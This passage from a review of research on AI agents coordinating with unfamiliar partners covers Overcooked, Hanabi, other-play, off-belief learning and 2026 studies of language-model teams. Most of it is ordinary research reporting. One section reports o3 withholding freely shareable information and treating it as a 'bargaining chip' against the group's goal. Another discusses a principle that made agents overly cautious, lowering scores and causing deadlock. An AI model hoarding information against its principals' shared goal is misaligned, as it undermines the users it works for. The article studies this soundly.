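In the first two kitchens, agents did as well with new partners as with their own, even after the usual training. Varied starts removed 87% of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Cross-play scores in the last two kitchens more than doubled, but self-play scores rose too, so part of the gap remained.

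Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar states and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of coordination with new partners. The Forced Coordination result supports this well. The Coordination Ring result is less clear, because a gap of 71 points remained, and some of it may come from agents circulating in opposite directions. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play, so training had partly prepared each agent for these particular partners. Entirely new partners might create states that the training didn't cover.

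### When only one cook knows the recipe

The new environment, OvercookedV2, makes it harder for agents to succeed without coordinating. Kitchens have several ingredients, the required recipe changes, and each cook sees only nearby squares. In many layouts, only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to prepare it.

The kind of layout determines how the cook who knows the recipe can communicate it. In the first, the cook can press a button that displays the recipe, for a small penalty, so the partner doesn't have to interpret a code. In the second, there is no button, but both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct, so they could agree on a signal by trial and error during the game. In the third, the cook can only show the recipe by putting the first ingredient into the pot.

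Gessler and colleagues tested ten agents per method. The table gives average scores in the simpler layout of each kind, with self-play first and cross-play second. A score can fall below zero because agents lose points for wrong deliveries and for pressing the button.

| Training method | Button shows the recipe | Feedback after delivery | Demonstration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 | 172, 36 |
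| Self-play with varied starts | 156, −17 | 161, −55 | 170, 112 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64, 46 | 35, 6 | 22, 1 |

Varied starts no longer come close to solving the problem, except perhaps in the demonstration kitchen, where cross-play scores rose from 36 to 112. Agents trained by self-play avoided the penalty for using the button by inventing codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner had learned a different code or none, so the pair stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. The card game Hanabi poses the same problem in a purer form.

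Fictitious co-play did best with new partners in the first two kinds of kitchen, but its scores were low even in self-play. Gessler and colleagues used a relatively small collection of partners and think a larger one might help. An agent that trains with many partners, each with its own code, also can't settle on one code in advance. It has to learn its current partner's code while they cook, and none of the tested methods did this well.

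### Language models as cooks

Language models already know about kitchens and recipes, which reinforcement-learning agents have to learn about by trial and error. But knowing how to make soup doesn't help an agent notice that its partner has switched from chopping to washing dishes. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) cites *Collab-Overcooked*, a 2025 benchmark for language-model cooks, among the studies in which such agents struggled to keep collaborating and to adapt when a teammate changed its behaviour.

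Their own work, from August 2026, tests whether agents fail to detect such changes or detect them but carry on as before. In their system, a language model chooses a task, such as chopping or plating, and a simpler program carries it out step by step. A separate calculation estimates the partner's current task from its movements. Suppose washing and chopping seem equally likely at first. A partner would step towards the sink 80% of the time if it were washing and 20% of the time if it were chopping. One step towards the sink raises the estimated probability of washing to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%.

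If the partner then does something a cook who is washing would be unlikely to do, the agent stops its own task and asks the language model for a new plan. It does this only if its previous estimate had high confidence and had been stable for a while, so one odd step in an uncertain situation doesn't disrupt its work.

Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that lacks this mechanism. They tested both in three kitchens with 12 unfamiliar partners that favoured different tasks. The last two columns give the share of decisions in which the agent did something that duplicated or didn't fit its partner's task, counting only decisions where it had identified that task correctly.

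| Kitchen | Partner's task identified, new agent | Partner's task identified, ProAgent | Unsuitable task anyway, new agent | Unsuitable task anyway, ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
| Forced Coordination | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

The two agents were equally good at identifying what their partner was doing, so ProAgent's extra mistakes came from failing to act on that information. An experiment with parts of the system removed supports this. In the open kitchen with partners that preferred plating and washing, the full system averaged 1,533 points. It averaged 1,405 when the estimate of what the partner was doing could interrupt a task but wasn't given to the language model, and 1,190 when the model received the estimate but couldn't be interrupted by it. But scores varied by more than 400 points between games, so these differences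 are less certain than the averages suggest.

Interrupting the agent more often didn't reliably improve its scores. In the same setting, an agent that replanned every ten steps made 43 new plans per game and earned 1,490 points, while the selective agent made only two new plans per game.

The better of two reinforcement-learning agents built to work with new partners still outscored the better version of Goel and colleagues' language-model agent in seven of nine combinations of kitchen and partner type, though in one case by only 3 points. In the ring-shaped kitchen with partners that preferred fetching ingredients, it earned 1,237 points against 506. Goel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the language model's choice of tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised scores in four of the nine combinations, lowered them in four and left one unchanged.

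## Hanabi and its small variants: signals without an agreed code

In some OvercookedV2 kitchens, trained agents invented private codes for the recipe that new partners couldn't understand. The card game Hanabi poses the same problem on almost every turn.

Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

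- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, which restores a token.
- **Play.** The player puts down a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, the team gains a point. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

A perfect score is 25, and under the published rules a team that loses all its lives scores 0. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for artificial agents in their paper *The Hanabi Challenge*. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints: the eight it starts with, up to 17 regained by discarding, and four for completing stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams make each hint convey more than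 its literal meaning.

### What one hint can carry

Suppose the red stack is still empty, and your partner tells you that one of your cards is red. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so if you can't see any other red cards, the chance that yours is playable is 30%. You would normally need a second hint to tell you that it is a 1, but if you both follow the convention that a hint about a single card means "play it", you can play the card immediately.

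That convention is easy to guess, because a partner has little reason to point out a useless card. Other conventions are arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left.

The most efficient codes make almost no use of a hint's literal meaning. HatBot, a hand-written program described by Bard and colleagues, assigns a number to each possible recommendation, such as "play your second card". Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 7, and the recommendations for the other four players are 3, 5, 1 and 6. These add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so the program gives the hint that stands for 7. The player whose number is 3 can see the other three hands, works out their numbers and adds them up to get 12. Only adding 3 would give a remainder of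 7, so the player knows to follow recommendation 3. The others do the same, and all four learn what to do from one hint, provided that they all know the code. A program using a related code averaged 24.89 points in five-player games, compared with 16.80 for the better of two learning agents.

### High scores that vanish with new partners

Learning agents did much better with two players. The best in Bard and colleagues' tests averaged 23.92 with its training partner. But when the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, scores fell sharply, in some cases to almost zero, even though each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to tell its partner which card to play.

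Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the gap for a stronger training method, SAD. Twelve agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent named a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play the second.

Zero-shot coordination means working with a stranger without practicing together first. The developers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game.

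### Other-play: training with relabelled colours

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and if they choose the same lever they earn what it pays. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the levers that pay 1 and earns a perfect score with its training partner. With a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random, it averages only about 0.11. The strangers would do better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one both can single out.

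Self-play looks for policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂), the average reward when one agent follows π₁ and the other π₂. Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game itself unchanged. For Hanabi, this takes three steps:

1. List the relabellings. The five colours can swap names without affecting the rules, which gives 120 possibilities.
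2. Before each training game, draw a relabelling at random for each agent separately, so that one agent's blue may be the other's red.
3. Train the agents as usual to maximise their shared score.

The code "blue means play your first card" now fails in training, because the partner may see the hint as yellow. Ranks can't be relabeled this way, because a 1 must be played before a 2, so hints about rank remain reliable.

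| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable, safe to discard or unknown. It raised scores with new partners slightly more than other-play did, probably because it encourages agents to rely on what they know about their cards. Combining the two methods worked best.

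Other-play can't remove a code that treats all colours alike. One of the trained agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are relabelled. The method also needs a list of allowed relabellings in advance. Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked this list depends on the kitchen, since up and down are interchangeable in some layouts but not in others.

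Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent, counting the points from games in which they lost all their lives. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. A high score with such similar agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent can play with people.

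### Off-belief learning: reading hints literally

If your partner tells you that a card is green, you know it is green. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call this grounded information in *Off-Belief Learning*. To work out from the hint whether the card is also playable, you have to infer why your partner mentioned it, which requires assuming something about how your partner plays.

Off-belief learning controls that assumption. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. It values an action a as

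Q(a | h) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) · (r + V₁)

Here h is everything the agent has seen, and the sum runs over every possible state s of the hidden cards. P is the probability of that state if π₀ chose the earlier moves, r is the immediate reward, and V₁ is the expected future reward if all players follow π₁. When π₀ moves at random, the agent learns only a hint's literal content, because a random player has no reason for choosing that hint.

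In Hanabi, training works as follows:

1. Generate games with π₀ and train a neural network on them to guess a player's own hand from what that player has seen.
2. At each turn of training, draw a possible hand from this network. Simulate the agent's move and its partner's reply from there, using the current version of π₁.
3. Adjust the estimated value of the move to fit the simulated result.
4. When π₁ is finished, use it as the new π₀ and repeat the process to train the next level.

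A level-1 agent takes hints literally but still learns to give useful ones, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts, so it can infer more from a hint. These inferences bring back conventions, but in principle every training run develops the same ones.

The next table compares other-play with off-belief learning in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives their scores when paired with a program trained to imitate human games from an online platform.

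| Method | Training partner | Separately trained partners | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 result shows that a team can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. Conventions add about three more, and by level 4 the agents gain almost all of that and can still play with strangers. The imitation program is only a rough substitute for people, as the Overcooked results showed, but the low score of other-play agents with it suggests that they still depend on habits that people don't share.

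Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of relabellings, but it guarantees that separate runs reach the same policy only in games where players take turns. In the game of left and right, where both players choose at once, separate runs could still settle on different sides. Researchers can avoid this by having the players move in sequence and hiding the first move from the second player. But the order can affect the resulting policy, so separate developers would have to use the same order.

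### Cat and Dog: when a signal is worth the risk

Hu and colleagues also designed a much smaller game that isolates the choice between a risky code and a safe alternative. Unlike the version with buttons and bulbs in the Overcooked study, this one needs an agreed code.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice adds or subtracts points. She can also remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and earns 0.5.

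| Alice's choice | Bob shares her code | Bob has the opposite code | Average if codes are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Bob guesses, and the probability that he shares Alice's code is p. Signalling then earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, which beats the sure 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes, so with a stranger p is one half and Alice should remove the wall.

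Agents trained by self-play signalled with the light, and when paired with strangers they earned 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Agents trained by off-belief learning earned 5 every time. Bob interprets the light as if Alice had chosen at random, so he learns nothing from it and takes 0.5 rather than guess. Alice anticipates this, so she expects 0.5 from signalling, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from showing him the animal, and she shows it. An agent that expects its partner's *future* moves to be random as well can't find this solution. It ends the game for 1 point, since a Bob who moved at random would not use what he saw.

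### Language models and their "natural" codes

Language models might do better, because they can reason in words about the lack of an agreed code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Cat and Dog and other small games. Text agents chose one action at a time, while code agents wrote a program that could play both roles. In the prompts, the researchers explained how they would pair the agents and told them to aim for high scores with other partners, so the agents knew what to prepare for.

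The table gives the failure rates of text agents playing with copies of themselves in nine games. The second figure in each cell is the rate after the researchers added a written principle, explained below.

| Game | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal the animal or reveal it | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
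| The same, with scrambled signals | Find a code without seeing which signal a button sends | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card when only one code is best | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a hidden card when two codes are equally good | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap places where only one can pass | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
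| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that pay well together | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever despite different numbering | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both models fail in all of the nine games except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. This is a strict reading, since they count even Grok's 4% failure rate in Ad-Hoc Conventions as a failure because the games are so simple. But their definition of a failed game is lenient in Permuted Levers, where a pair fails only if it never matches in ten rounds.

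Pairs of different models show clashing codes more directly. In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used the light to mean "cat". It noted in its reasoning that the code was arbitrary, with "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", and that removing the wall was very safe. It went for the 10 points anyway, as if Bob were very likely to share its code. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural convention was "light on = dog".

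Other failures were unrelated to a stranger's code. When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. That signal carries no information, so even a perfect copy of Alice couldn't identify the animal from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the wall.

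Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse, though it should have helped if they had a stable idea of the natural code. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to doing so about 5% of the time, and it turned on the light the rest of the time.

### When names help and when they mislead

Code agents wrote programs in which many of the codes came from the order of the words. Some programs put cat before dog and on before off, so they matched the cat with the light on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched the cat with the light off. In Cat and Dog, programs averaged 9.75 points when the same program played both roles, 2.41 when paired with a different program by the same model, and −0.51 when paired with a program by a different model.

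Players can coordinate by the order of names if they all order them the same way. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the safe choice earns 8 points, and either of two codes earns 10 if both players use the same one. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all matched the first card with action A and the second with action C. A reinforcement-learning agent that sees no names would have to take the safe 8. But Hayler and colleagues point out that alphabetical order can change with the language. For example, cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

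Labels can also distract agents from an otherwise obvious choice. In a variation on the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its programs.

### More reasoning, mixed results

In Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models became more likely to assume a shared code that did not exist when they reasoned longer. The evidence for Grok 4.1 Fast is weaker, because its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort differ by little more than chance would produce.

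Three newer models moved in the opposite direction. The table shows how often each removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol still signalled in most games, even though the older GPT-5.2 usually removed the wall. Neither reasoning effort nor general ability predicts the result well, because a model can use extra reasoning either to notice that no agreed code exists or to find a better argument for the code it prefers.

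### A shared principle and its price

Developers who can't agree on a code for every game might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues call written advice like this a coordination-friendly definition. In theirs, they tell agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and to check whether a different, equivalent code could replace this one and whether two identical players could swap roles.

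For Cat and Dog, this advice is almost the solution. The researchers tried all 16 pairings of four models, with each model playing both Alice and Bob. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the advice, but every pairing earned exactly 5 with it. Worked examples from three other games were much less reliable.

The principle's drawback appears in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where the players have ten rounds to develop a code. Revealing the answer every time earns 50 points in total. Suppose the players try a signal instead and the first guess is wrong. If Alice then keeps her code and Bob adopts it, they lose 10 points once and earn 90 in the remaining rounds, for a total of 80. Without the principle, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both fell to 50 because they kept choosing the safe option. The failure rates in the table don't show this loss, since 50 points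 counts as a success.

Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution preferable to relying on codes that may clash. That is sensible when a mistake does serious harm, but less so when players can learn from their mistakes. Off-belief learning would have the same weakness, since it interprets even a partner's repeated signals as random. Caution can also cause a deadlock, as in Brittle Bridge, where some agents with the principle waited for each other indefinitely. The researchers cite a video of two Waymo cars that similarly hesitated at a narrow passage as each tried to let the other go first.

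Code agents benefited less. The principle raised the average score when different models' programs played together from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog, but lowered it from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where word order had worked. The researchers also had a program search for a better principle. The principle it found was shorter and advised agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might plausibly have. It worked better than the hand-written version for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent.

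### Language models play the full game

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in full Hanabi, with ten games for each team size from two to five. They gave the models three levels of help:

- **Watson** describes the current state of the game and what each player knows directly from hints.
- **Sherlock** adds a computed list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, along with strategy advice and instructions to estimate probabilities.
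- **Mycroft** provides no such list, so each agent has to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

The best reasoning models, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Models without extended reasoning stayed below 10 with the Watson prompt, and all but one of them did worse with the extra help in the Sherlock prompt. When they had to keep their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 points lower, so some of their earlier success came from the program that tracked the cards for them. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced people at about 18 to 23 points. All of these models have newer successors, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

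Even a much higher score wouldn't show that a model can coordinate with strangers, because each team consisted of copies of one model with the same prompt, and copies may share habits that another model lacks. Scoring 15 to 18 points doesn't require a shared code either, since the level-1 agents in off-belief learning reached nearly 21 in two-player games by reading hints literally. The scoring was also more generous, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points instead of getting the 0 that the published rules give.

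Ramesh and colleagues tested one mixture of models, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini 11.3, and teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. If the two models had used clashing codes, the mixed teams should have scored lower than both unmixed teams. The result is some evidence that language models play together more easily than the reinforcement-learning agents of 2020, but it comes from only one pair of models, and both had the same instructions.

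Hayler and colleagues found more problems in a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Typically, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, a rule that experienced players call the Good Touch Principle, but the player giving the hint had not followed that rule. Neither the hand-written principle nor the automatically discovered one raised scores.

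## Language-model teams with a common goal

In Overcooked and Hanabi, agents often have to guess what their partners know or intend. Language-model agents that do office work can write to each other, and they usually work for the same user towards the same goal. Even so, teams of these agents often did much worse than a simple program or a single agent in experiments from 2026.

### When helping costs nothing

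Yadav and colleagues had ten copies of a model play a 20-round game that resembles work in a company. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, that are spread among the agents. A public directory lists who has what. Agents lose nothing by sharing, since they keep a copy of everything they send and can send as many messages as they like.

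The agents' stated goal is to maximise the group's revenue. The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204. The table shows each model's output as a share of that average, first in normal play, then with one side of the exchange automated, and then with two of the remedies the researchers tried.

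| Model | Normal play | Software answers requests | Software makes requests | Written steps | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 75% | 70% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 95% | 19% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 26% | 86% | 37% | 33% |
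| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 14% | 30% | 10% | 7% |

When software answers every request, an agent can fail only by not asking for what it needs or not submitting its work. When software makes the requests, the agent mainly has to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly at asking but well at answering, so it was apparently willing to help. o3 did well at asking and badly at answering, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly at both.

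Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini and GPT-5 mini as models that fail to cooperate, but the evidence for o3-mini is weaker than for o3. o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17% when software made its requests for it, and unwillingness to share doesn't explain why it did so much worse with less to do. In that condition it also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95% in normal play. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece, so the agents may have struggled to keep up. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information, bargain with it or put its own tasks first, compared with 39% of o3's.

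Withholding doesn't fully explain o3's low score either. In normal play, o3 answered 60% of requests and GPT-5 mini only 45%, yet o3 completed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5 mini. One reason is that o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks that were ready. It submitted all of them when software answered its requests, so it was able to submit tasks, but dealing with the other agents seems to have interfered. o3 often treated information as something to trade. In one note it called an item "a great bargaining chip", although it would have lost nothing by giving the item away.

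Writing out the three steps of the best policy doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a task earned, nearly tripled o3's output. Hiding the other agents' revenue, public notices and each agent's own earlier thoughts raised o3-mini's output by 29%. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, but its results varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

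Yadav and colleagues conclude that instructions help models that lack competence, while payments help models that don't cooperate. The results only loosely support this. GPT-5 mini gained more from instructions than from payment, perhaps because the instructions also told agents to answer requests. Once o3 earned money by answering requests, it should have answered all of them if it were purely selfish, but it answered only 69%. The payment gave agents a private reason to share, so the improvement doesn't show that o3 had adopted the group's goal.

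General ability predicted these results poorly. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a public chatbot rating was only 0.16. However, eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all of them date from 2025.

### The cost of splitting a puzzle

Each agent in that experiment still had its own tasks and earnings. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, removed this source of conflict by giving two agents a single puzzle to solve together. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, nearly all of which one agent can usually solve alone, and gave each agent half of the information. In a maze, for example, each agent sees about half of the squares, and between them they see the whole map.

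The collaboration tax is the average score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the average score of two copies with half each. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Sun and colleagues ran each of 11 models 50 times per puzzle and condition. In another condition, one agent received both halves as separate descriptions, so it had to combine them but didn't have to communicate.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two separate halves | Two agents, one half each | Average share of solo score lost by pairs |
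|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as finding a path | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Relational, such as questions about a family tree | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraints, such as scheduling meetings | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

On average, pairs scored 28% below the solo score. Combining the two halves of the information was fairly easy for a single agent and accounts for only 14 to 20% of the loss. The rest appeared when the same information was split between two agents who had to talk to each other.

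Stronger models generally lost less by working together. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93, against 0.99 for one copy alone, while the weakest models lost about half of their solo score. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one agent. Newer models may therefore lose little on puzzles of this size. This pattern differs from Yadav and colleagues' results, possibly because an agent here has no tasks of its own and nothing to gain by bargaining.

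### Four places where conversations fail

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations, then sorted the failures by which of four stages they arose in. The stages come from research on how people reach a shared understanding in conversation.

- Grounding means that every claim comes from something one of the agents can see. In a street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed its walls, and the pair planned a route around walls that didn't exist.
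- Querying means asking the partner for a specific missing fact. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle without ever asking for one, and filled in 1 of 12 cells correctly.
- Integration means writing down the combined picture before proposing an answer. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a single move in a maze and then ended the conversation.
- Re-derivation means that the partner works through the proposed answer again before accepting it. In another maze, one agent drew a combined map with a wall across its own route, then ended the conversation before its partner could check.

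Two thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these faults, and 13% had none, so the transcripts alone can't show which fault caused a failure. Human experts who labelled 100 conversations agreed fairly well with the automated labels, though less well on re-derivation.

Changing the agents' instructions gives better evidence of cause. Sun and colleagues told agents to cite the source of each claim, ask at least one specific question, write a combined summary and recompute the answer before finishing. Together, these recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 percentage points). The agents wrote longer messages but took fewer turns, averaging 15.9 instead of 18.2.

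The researchers then left out one instruction at a time. Recomputing seemed to matter most for spatial puzzles, citing sources for relational puzzles, and asking questions for constraint puzzles, but the margins of error are wide. Since the models didn't change, at least part of the loss came from conversational habits that instructions can correct, though more than half of the loss remained.

A strong partner can make up for much of a weak one's shortfall. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87, and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. One of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a similar effect as partners. All the puzzles were computer-generated and involved only two agents, so losses may differ in larger teams that write software or reports.

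### Handing over and acting at the same moment

Some joint work also depends on timing. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of three agents in ALEM, a simulated world where they explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters for up to 10,000 steps. Each agent has a speciality, such as mining, and all three can send messages.

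ALEM contains two main kinds of coordination task. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within 17 steps on the easiest setting and 6 on the hardest. In a synchronous task, two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same step. Some synchronous tasks give no reward unless enough agents take part. Others give a smaller reward to an agent that acts alone, as in the stag hunt.

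This isn't quite a team game, because each agent earns its own rewards and only those who take part in a joint action get the bonus. But Tessera and colleagues report a single score for the whole team, which counts an achievement once if any member reaches it. The table gives results on the hardest setting, as shares of the maximum possible reward.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
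| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Average of all 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Reinforcement-learning agents after a billion steps of training | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro at ordinary tasks but earned less than a quarter as much from coordination. A model can therefore play the game well without coordinating well. The human result is only a rough reference point because it comes from one two-hour session, in which the three researchers played only 455 steps. They might have gone much further with more time.

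Handovers proved easier than synchronous tasks because the second agent doesn't have to arrive at an exact moment. Suppose an agent knows only that its partner will arrive within the next five steps. A handover with a five-step deadline works whichever of those steps the partner arrives in. If both must act in the same step, an agent that picks one of the five at random is right only a fifth of the time. The agents can fix this by agreeing on a step, but they also have to choose the same target and get into position. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned only 18% of the available reward on the synchronous tasks that give no reward for acting alone, and no other language model earned more than 9%.

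Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed little. Gemini used 36% of its messages to coordinate timing, compared with 22% for Gemma, and more often told teammates what to do.

Cutting Gemini's reasoning to the lowest setting reduced its coordination score to 9.7%. Reasoning was associated with free-riding in some public goods games, but here it helped agents plan joint actions. Reasoning also helped with ordinary tasks, so the benefit wasn't specific to cooperation.

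Teams that combined different models did worse than expected at coordination. Tessera and colleagues compared the scores of six mixed teams with an expected score, the average for the same models in teams of their own copies. All six scored lower than expected on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though five scored higher on ordinary tasks. Coordination scores also varied with the models' roles. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, against an expected 11.9%.

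These results seem to conflict with those from Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where mixed pairs did better than the average of their members. This may be because a strong partner can find the path through a maze alone once it has learned the other half, but can't perform another agent's part of a synchronous action. Different models may also describe or time their plans differently, much as separately trained Hanabi agents use different codes.

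### Do the classic games predict teamwork?

Testing a team on realistic work is slow and expensive, so a short game that predicted the result would be useful. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* claims to have found such games. The University of Michigan researchers tested 41 openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters in six games. Usually, two groups of five copies of a model played five rounds.

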